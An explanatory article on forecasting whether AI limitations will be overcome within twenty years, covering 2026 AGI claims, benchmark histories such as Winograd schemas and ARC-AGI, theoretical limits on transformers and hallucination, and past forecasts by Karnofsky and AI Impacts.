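# Forecasting whether the known limits of AI will be overcome within two decades

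## What is being forecast and why over twenty years

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people do by thinking. The leading systems of 2026 are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text from a very large amount of it and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. How long their well-known weaknesses will last matters to governments, companies and anyone choosing a career, and forecasts differ widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a chance of under 1 percent that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Three years later, the president of a leading AI company told reporters that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly AI as capable as people,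 had begun. The disagreement is partly about what the machines can do and partly about what the terms mean.

### What AGI means, and where AI stands

OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the briefing, which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared in a post that AGI had arrived. Huang had said so in March too, but Fortune (2026) reported that he was then answering a podcaster whose unusual test was whether an AI could build a technology business worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO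 Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that the September post did not mention this test.

As of December 2026, AI performs very well in some areas and unevenly in others. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scores 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In September, OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society described it on 10 September. Scores are lower on tests of ordinary computer work, at 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he asked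 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move some old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires AI to match the cognitive range of a well-educated adult across ten domains; GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Others require AI to automate AI research, or to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who apply different definitions to the same systems get very different dates. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*,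 that AGI came with the first large language models, which were clumsy but general. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, has used Astra and finds it lacks a creative spark.

Forecasts can also be ambiguous about what has to happen by the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it affects the economy. Productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 might both be right.

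### Limits, and how to tell when one has gone

A narrower target avoids much of this. A limit is something that AI systems of a given date cannot do, or cannot do reliably, defined so that a test could show it has been overcome. The definition specifies the task, the required success rate, and the tools, help and budget the system is allowed. A limit has been overcome when some system meets that standard, by any method, on examples it has not seen before. Muehlhauser argued in a 2016 study of AI timelines that a capability is probably easier to predict than the technical solution that achieves it, because people have stronger incentives to reach the capability than to reach it in any particular way.

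The claim that AI has no common sense is not yet a limit in this sense, because nobody could say what would refute it. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a testable version, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. In the best-known item, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the examiners pick one of the two sentences at random, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right half the time, no better than guessing, while people should score close to 100 percent.

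At a public competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 one program scored 72.5 percent on the standard set, and that November another scored 90.1 percent, so as measured by this test, the limit had nearly been overcome.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include people who built the challenge, say that AI had not acquired common sense. They now think that solving these puzzles is a poor measure of commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. His warning came eight years before the result, which makes it less likely that critics were just changing their standard after AI had met it. AI can pass a precise test without resolving the vaguer worry behind it, so it is worth asking in advance what else AI should be able to do if it passes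 for the right reasons.

One problem with newer tests of everyday reasoning is that their human baselines can be imprecise. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps, the human average is 83.7 percent, just above the 81.9 percent scored by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 percent on the leaderboard, according to Tabbit. But the human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, sampling error alone is about five points either way, so the test cannot distinguish either model's score from the human average.

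### Four ways a limit can go

The simplest route is scaling: using more computing power, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Sarma and colleagues cite, and measured performance has improved with it in a fairly regular way.

Better engineering around a model can also overcome a limit without changing the model. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Anyone who had attributed the lower score to the model alone would have greatly overestimated how far away a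 solution was.

A new training method is a third possibility. In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better on Winograd-style questions than always giving the most common answer. The programs that scored above 90 percent a year later were also large pretrained language models, but their developers had trained them further on problems of this kind. In 2011, the people who set the test had expected that a machine would need to draw on a body of commonsense knowledge to pass it, which seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong.

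Finally, overcoming a limit may require a conceptual breakthrough, a new idea that more computing power, data and engineering could not replace. The usual example is deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which underlies today's systems. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010, before entrants adopted deep learning, to 3.6 percent in 2015. A trained person's error rate was 5.1 percent. Even this example is mixed, because deep learning became usable only after decades of hardware improvements.

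The routes blur into each other, then, but the distinction matters because they leave such different evidence. Computing power can be plotted on a graph years ahead. Engineering fixes and new training methods tend to come in a steady trickle, which a forecaster can at least count. An idea that nobody has had yet leaves no trace at all. (A few limits follow from proof or physical law, and none of the four routes removes those.)

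### Whether scaling is enough

Much of the disagreement about dates is over what it will take to overcome the remaining limits. Sarma and colleagues call this the capability crux and describe it as arguably the central dispute in AGI forecasting. It has two parts, whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains add up to general intelligence. A forecaster can expect further gains and still think they won't add up to general intelligence.

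People who say yes to both point out that the relation between computing power and performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason why it should break at any particular size. They expect only minor improvements to the design. Their forecasts for AGI range from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

Researchers in the opposing camp agree that present methods fall short, but they disagree about most other things. Some think deep learning is a sound foundation that needs a few specific additions, such as better ways to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and they tend to expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds that systems which produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they have no internal model of the world and cannot plan. He has proposed a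 different architecture, but thinking that a new idea is necessary does not require thinking it is far off. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer.

The most sceptical critics, such as Gary Marcus, doubt that deep learning can reach AGI at all. On this view, AGI requires a new paradigm and will arrive in the 2050s or later. A twenty-year window closes in the mid-2040s, in the middle of the range of dates the second camp expects. The forecast therefore depends less on whether new ideas are needed than on how many are needed and how fundamental they must be.

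Some in this camp make the stronger claim that present systems cannot make the creative leaps needed to invent their own successors, so human researchers will have to. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, if it holds up, would make this harder to defend as a general claim about creativity. Mathematics has the advantage that proofs can be checked, though, while a new design for a learning system has to be tested in slow and expensive experiments.

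According to Sarma and colleagues, the dispute would be settled by whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on tasks that are really new to them. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is roughly that kind of evidence, and it favours the scaling side. It is not decisive, because the adapter made a large difference and the benchmark's organisers caution that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

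### Two ways to reach a probability

To estimate the chance that a particular limit will be overcome within twenty years, a forecaster can take an inside view or an outside view. The inside view is based on the details of the case, such as what seems to cause the limit, who is working on it, and which remedies look promising. The outside view is based mostly on similar past cases, such as the limits that experts named twenty years ago. Those cases are the reference class, and the share of them that have since been overcome is the base rate.

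A well-known 2016 forecast used some of each. Holden Karnofsky was then helping to decide whether Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, should prioritise AI risk. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI meant AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that is hard to check, Karnofsky added more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably be enough. One was AI that could do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

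Karnofsky's forecast relied mostly on the inside view. Three young researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, listed the core unsolved problems in AI. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems looked as if they might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning might be enough. The obvious objection, which the essay acknowledges, is that the advisers were Karnofsky's friends and in no way a representative sample.

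Karnofsky offered two precedents for an outside view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both within about the last 10,000 years. The essay does not calculate a base rate from them, but two events in 10,000 years imply a 0.4 percent chance (20/5,000) of another in any twenty years. Counting only the last 300 years, which include the industrial revolution, raises that to nearly 7 percent (20/300). The shorter period is a somewhat biased choice because it starts just before the event it counts. However, each revolution sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely, which is a reason to give recent centuries more weight. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than sixteen, and the historical record doesn't show which period to use.

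A single forecast also cannot be marked right or wrong afterwards. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten, and checking that takes many forecasts. Transformative AI will either exist in 2036 or not, and neither outcome would refute "at least 10 percent". Karnofsky thought a thorough investigation would fairly probably end at 10 percent or above, and almost certainly at 1 percent or above. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5 percent chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same period. He conceded that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI in the coming decades, but argued that an organisation still has to act on some number, and that a year of looking had turned up no good argument for a lower one.

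### Why twenty years

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky gave a practical reason for the twenty-year window. Philanthropy often works by building up a field of research, which is slow, so something that might happen within twenty years is already urgent for a funder. Much the same is true for governments that must train specialists or set up regulators before they need them.

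Twenty years is also long enough for research to change direction more than once. A twenty-year forecast made in 2006 would have had to allow for the rise of deep learning in image recognition, language models that beat the Winograd test, and the systems that people now call AGI.

A less flattering explanation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to get attention and far enough off for a string of half-imagined breakthroughs to have happened. He added that it is about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers, which limits the embarrassment if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis that partly supports this suspicion. In it, forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction, though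 the data are thin.

That bias affects people who are asked when something will happen and answer "in about twenty years". It is less of a danger when they are asked how probable the event is within a fixed window, since they can answer 2 percent or 90 percent. But a forecast for a fixed window doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated on his blog, Cold Takes, that the probability of transformative AI was more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These estimates implied at least an even chance that it would not arrive within twenty years, though Karnofsky still thought it more likely than not to arrive this century.

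## Limits of principle and limits of present methods

Before estimating when a limit will be overcome, a forecaster needs to know whether it can be. A limit of principle is one that no system of a stated kind can escape, because a proof or a physical law rules it out. A limit of present methods comes from today's designs and training, and other designs or training might not have it. The chance of overcoming a limit of principle is zero over any period, but a proof about one kind of system does not apply to a system that lacks the feature the proof relies on.

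Claims that AI can never do something are far more common than proofs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted well-known sceptical arguments by what they would have to establish. Some would have to show that no computer can produce human-level language, or that doing so would take an infeasible amount of computing. Others would have to show that it can't be learned from any feasible amount of data, that the models can't represent it, or that it isn't a matter of computation at all. Many of the arguments were about learning even when they sounded like stronger claims, and most are far from proof.

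There are proofs about what a language model can compute in one pass, whether it must sometimes state falsehoods, and whether a machine could learn human-like behaviour from data. The assumptions behind each proof deserve as much attention as the theorem.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within each layer, all positions draw on information from other positions at the same time. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer text requires more parallel computation in each layer but still passes through the same number of layers.

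Following a long sequence of swaps shows why this could be a problem. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA and finally CEBAD. At one swap per round, 1,000 swaps take 1,000 rounds. A team of helpers could finish in 10 rounds by merging consecutive swaps in pairs into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on, which cuts 1,000 instructions to 500, then 250, and eventually one. A million swaps would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

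Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general result of this kind. They assumed that the model answers immediately after reading its input, and that it stores numbers with limited precision, so that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a network of simple counting gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input gets, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. (A counting gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on.)

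TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). It probably does not include solving systems of linear equations or tracking five or more cups as they are swapped. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so more precise arithmetic would not help.

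"Probably" is needed because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the question as open. The theorem is certain, but the conclusion that a one-pass transformer cannot follow swaps depends on a related conjecture, which most specialists believe.

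The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it rules out much less than it seems to for inputs of ordinary length. If two layers were enough for each round of merging, a 40-layer model could in principle follow a million swaps in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would probably have similar limits. Transformers are practical to train at enormous scale because they do so much in parallel, so this would be a weakness of scaling itself. They also noted in passing that their assumptions exclude models that read their own earlier output, as chatbots do with every word they write.

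### What changes when the model writes down its steps

A model that uses a chain of thought writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering. With the cups, it can write BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. It can easily work out each new line in one pass because it needs only the previous line and the next instruction, so 1,000 swaps take about 1,000 short lines.

How much chain of thought helps in general depends on how many steps the model may write. Most of the results below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), and the rest come from Kolaitis and Sengupta.

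| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading, including the swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything any computer can compute |

The result about P has two parts. First, an ordinary computer can carry out each pass of a transformer reasonably fast, so a reasonable number of passes cannot take the model outside P. Second, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses the text it has already produced as memory. To find the symbol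 at the current spot on the tape, it adds up all the past movements to get the position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written then.

This half of the proof uses a slightly altered design and an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which positions use information from each other). It also ignores how much computation is needed. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means 100 million passes through the model, which Merrill and Sabharwal expect would usually be impractical with a large model. These theorems also concern what some setting of the model's weights could compute, and training might not find that setting.

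Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by another route in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showing that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. A model can also take steps without writing text, by running its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such looping can do at least as much as the same number of written steps, as long as the computation involves no randomness.

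Most current language models use written reasoning of this kind. Researchers had already tried it by 2021, a year before the TC⁰ paper appeared. The paper's theorem still holds, but anyone who predicted from it in 2022 that language models would never follow long chains of dependent steps would have been wrong.

### Must language models state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no amount of progress will eliminate hallucinations. They define a language model as any computer program that answers every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

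The proof uses a trick that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. Suppose there are only three models. Model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, model 2 answers "no" to question 2, and model 3 answers "yes" to question 3. If the true answers are defined as "no", "yes" and "no", every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an endless list of every model of a given kind at every stage of its training, so neither a better design nor more training helps. If the true answer to question 10 must differ from the answers of all the first ten models, and the same rule applies to every other question, then every model on the list is wrong infinitely often.

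This proof is valid, but it defines truth as a function built to contradict the models. Real facts, such as those of chemistry or the dates of battles, are not constructed that way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", while acknowledging that the proof needs a truth defined from outside the list of models. The theorem does not settle whether some model could get every fact right in a particular body of real facts.

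"Infinitely often" is also weaker than it sounds. A model that erred only on questions more than a million characters long would be wrong infinitely often, and hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a somewhat stronger version of the theorem and makes the same point in its title. The practical importance of the errors depends on how likely the questions that cause them are to come up.

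The result depends on whether abstaining counts as an error. Xu and colleagues count only the one correct answer as right, so "I don't know" is an error by definition. If it were always acceptable, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and the theorem would fail. That program would be useless, but it shows that the real difficulty is a trade-off between how many questions a system answers and how many of those answers are wrong. A test could show whether a system answers 90 percent of a given set of questions and gets fewer than one answer in 1,000 wrong, and none of these proofs rules out such a system.

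The construction fails for a system that can look up the truth itself. If the system can open the register that holds the answer, or carry out the measurement, it can copy what it finds, and a truth cannot be the opposite of a faithful copy of itself. Adding a fixed database is not enough, because the model and its database together are just another program, for which someone could define another contrary truth.

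Xu and colleagues also mention a different result, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which gives a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models, even if the training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in text. For example, a model predicting the words after "Her birthday is" for an unknown person does best by spreading its probability over all 365 days. If it then has to pick a date, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Further training can teach it to write "I don't know" instead, which makes it more truthful but worse at predicting what people write, since people who begin such a sentence usually finish it with a date. The minimum rate therefore need not apply to the system that developers build from a calibrated model.

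### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The most ambitious of the three arguments comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper claims to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the computing required grows out of all proportion as situations become more complex. It concludes that anything built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

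They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Ingenia only has to find one whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. They reason that if this is infeasible for Ingenia, it is also infeasible for real engineers, who have worse data.

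The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already regard as intractable. A solver receives strings labelled 0 or 1 and must determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast learning method that always worked would make this easy, because the solver could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program did appreciably better than chance. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast learning method can work on every such set of examples.

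Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the words "every such set". The proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is a particular, highly structured source. For instance, people playing chess make legal moves, and what people see has the regularities of natural images. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail to learn the scrambled answers.

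To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy substituted another task into it. If "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", the collection used in the contest that deep learning won in the 2010s, the same steps would prove that machines cannot learn something they have already learned. They would also prove that no machine could learn to separate dark images from bright ones.

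A small correction does not seem enough to fix the weakness this objection identifies. Guerzhoy considers several repairs, including one based on the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, even those that cannot be learned from their results. But people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a record of the written steps might make the learning problem much easier. A repair would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for learning methods' built-in preferences for some patterns, which may happen to suit human data.

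The theorem gives a forecaster no reason to lower an estimate. That does not show that human behaviour is feasible to learn, and Guerzhoy does not say that it is. Guerzhoy's later *Taxonomizing* paper adds a more general reason to doubt claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, either a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a fairly strong reply to claims of impossibility, but it is weaker for a twenty-year forecast, because evolution had billions of years and did not work by copying examples of human behaviour.

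### How far away the physical bounds are

Physics sets limits that no redesign can remove. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists several: no signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), and there are limits on how fast computation can run and how much information can be stored in a given amount of matter or space.

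Rough arithmetic shows that these limits do little to constrain a forecast about human-level ability. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and light is about 2.5 million times faster. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A brain uses roughly 20 watts, which at that minimum is enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If a brain handles around 10¹⁵ signals between nerve cells each second, which is a generous round figure, the limit is almost seven million times higher. Even if each signal were worth a thousand bit erasures, the limit would still be nearly 7,000 times higher, and a machine could use more than 20 watts.

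Genewein and colleagues accordingly think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if many systems can work together. They also describe a theoretical ceiling, an idealised agent called AIXI that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power. That suggests there is no natural stopping point at the human level, although the known approximations are far too slow to be useful. (Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, is one of the report's authors.)

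Logic and complexity theory also set limits, but most of these concern perfect solutions to the hardest cases. Perfect chess would require searching an impossibly large tree of moves, yet programs play superb chess on modest hardware. Genewein and colleagues say that such negative results "may be quite vacuous" as predictions of what a system can do. A useful negative result would have to identify tasks that lack even a good approximate solution, and little is known about which tasks those are. Conjectures about how hard a problem is are also less secure than physical constants. Their report mentions that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size.

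The limits more likely to matter within twenty years are practical. Growing cells and building factories take time, and no simulation can yet replace most experiments on living things. A limit such as "AI cannot develop a new treatment and show that it works" could therefore last longer than any weakness in reasoning, because trials are slow for AI and human researchers alike.

### A test for claimed limits of principle

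A reader can catch most of the errors described so far by asking whether the proof covers the whole system, including its tools, memory and any further training, and whether the same bound applies to humans.

Whether a limit applies to the whole system depends on how the forecaster defines it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers may well never be able to follow swap sequences of unlimited length in a single pass, but a notepad lets it follow long sequences of steps, so difficulty with long sequences in general was never a limit of principle. Proofs about a model with fixed weights may likewise not hold for one capable of continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills after training has ended. The hallucination theorem applies more broadly, because it covers every stage of training and any tool that is itself a program.

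But that theorem applies to people too. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers, someone could define a truth that contradicts them. The halting problem is also a limit of principle. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit seems to apply to people as well, since there is no sign that they can do it either. Such limits rule out infallible machines but have no bearing on whether machines will match people.

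A limit that applied to every possible computer but not to humans would be much more serious. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that one exists, partly on the basis of Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. In his view, human understanding may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. Gödel's theorem is certain, but it does not include the claim that humans escape it, which nobody has proved. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems an engineer would have to model. But even if mathematics cannot model a brain, a machine may not need to contain such a model to do the same work. Language models learned to hold conversations even though nobody had an adequate mathematical theory of conversation.

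Genewein and colleagues discuss a less sweeping idea, the "abstraction barrier", according to which systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The barrier clearly does not apply to humans, since they formed the concepts. The hypothesis concerns only one way of training, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning directly from sensors and experiments might overcome the barrier. If the barrier is real, it is probably a limit of present methods, and the forecast then depends on how long the alternative would take.

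Few impossibility arguments deserve to be fully accepted or fully dismissed, so it makes sense to assign each a probability of being correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance of overcoming some limit within twenty years if nothing rules it out in principle. A 5 percent chance that an impossibility argument is correct lowers the forecast to 57 percent (0.95 × 0.60), and a 50 percent chance lowers it to 30 percent.

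## What became of limits named in earlier years

Most claims that AI cannot do something come without a proof, so the best guide to how long they will hold is what happened to similar claims in the past. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, which the research group AI Impacts compiled in 2019, is a convenient record of such claims. It lists published arguments that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level AI, meaning roughly that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The compilers included any argument they found plausible or thought other researchers took seriously. They did not select arguments that were easy to test or likely to fail soon, so the list is a fairer sample than one compiled today.

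The entries are not independent opinions, though. All eight arguments about the details of the methods cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, six of them through his 2018 essay, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. AI Impacts also cited Brenden Lake and colleagues on causal models and on carrying lessons from one task to another, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks on common sense and robot hands. Some of the people it cited had not themselves said that current methods would fail, so when a limit has been overcome, that does not always mean someone's prediction was wrong.

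### The 2019 list in late 2026

AI Impacts did not attach tests to the claims, so the table pairs each claim with a test that critics or developers have used for it, or with the nearest substitute.

| Claimed obstacle | Test that stood for it | Status in late 2026 | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hunger: reaching human level takes more data than anyone can get | Learning grid puzzles from about 1,000 examples and nothing else | Not overcome | – |
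| Causal models of how the world works | ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions | Overcome in small games with fixed rules | Better models, and software that keeps their reasoning |
| Compositionality: combining known parts in new ways | Obeying "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice" | Overcome | Larger models and better prompts |
| Abstract rules, as opposed to statistical patterns | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles with a hidden rule | Overcome | Training models to reason before answering, and engineering |
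| Hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses | None agreed; writing software is a fair substitute | Largely overcome | Mostly scaling |
| Transfer of lessons to new tasks | Playing a game released after the model's training data ends | Overcome for some games | Probably scaling and reasoning training |
| Common sense | Winograd schemas | Test passed, capacity disputed | Large pretrained models with further training |
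| Open-ended question answering | None agreed; everyday use of chatbots | Largely overcome, with some false answers | Scaling and further training |
| Robot manipulation | Handling unfamiliar objects reliably | Not overcome | – |

The table omits Marcus's argument that intelligence depends on innate knowledge, because that is a claim about where knowledge comes from and is hard to turn into a test of what a system can do.

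Some of these verdicts are more secure than others. On transfer, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game newer than its training data. But the game is a sequel, so the training data may have included a good deal about the original. On hierarchy, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model writing small software libraries for single games, with separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards. Writing such libraries would be hard without handling nested structure.

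AI's need for large amounts of training data has lasted better as a limit. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on little more than the puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the first ARC set and 7 percent of the second, and Vakde still considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI. Large models have avoided the problem by using far more data than any person sees. The original claim was about whether the supply of data would last until AI reached human level, and that remains undecided.

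### Winograd schemas

Scores on the Winograd schemas rose from 72.5 percent in May 2019 to 90.1 percent in November, which ended the schemas' usefulness as a test of common sense. AI Impacts was checking the sources for its list in August, so one of the list's eight arguments about methods lost its standard test within about three months.

The raw scores understate how fast this was, because guessing alone earns 50 percent. If a program knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the percentage it knows is twice its score minus 100. On this measure, a score of 72.5 percent means knowing 45 percent of the answers, and 90.1 percent means knowing about 80 percent. At the 2016 competition, five years after the challenge appeared, the percentage known was close to zero. A forecaster looking at the results up to then would have found no upward trend to extrapolate.

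Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote the 2015 essay on common sense that AI Impacts cites. In 2022 they, Vid Kocijan and others concluded that the programs had beaten the test without acquiring common sense. Their doubt has some basis, because the winning programs had extra training on questions of the same kind, though it could also look like critics protecting their claim.

Critics later designed tests of everyday reasoning with traps for language models. On one of these, SimpleBench, the best models of 2026 score about as well as the small sample of people who took it. Models' common sense, as the term is ordinarily used, may still be incomplete, but it has become much harder to write a short question that most people answer correctly but the best models get wrong.

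### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 and later co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so a system cannot pass by memorising answers. Two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 percent.

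For years, larger models barely improved scores on the ARC benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 percent. According to The Decoder, François Chollet took this as clear evidence that more pretraining alone does not produce flexible intelligence. In 2024, Chollet also said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field towards language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark.

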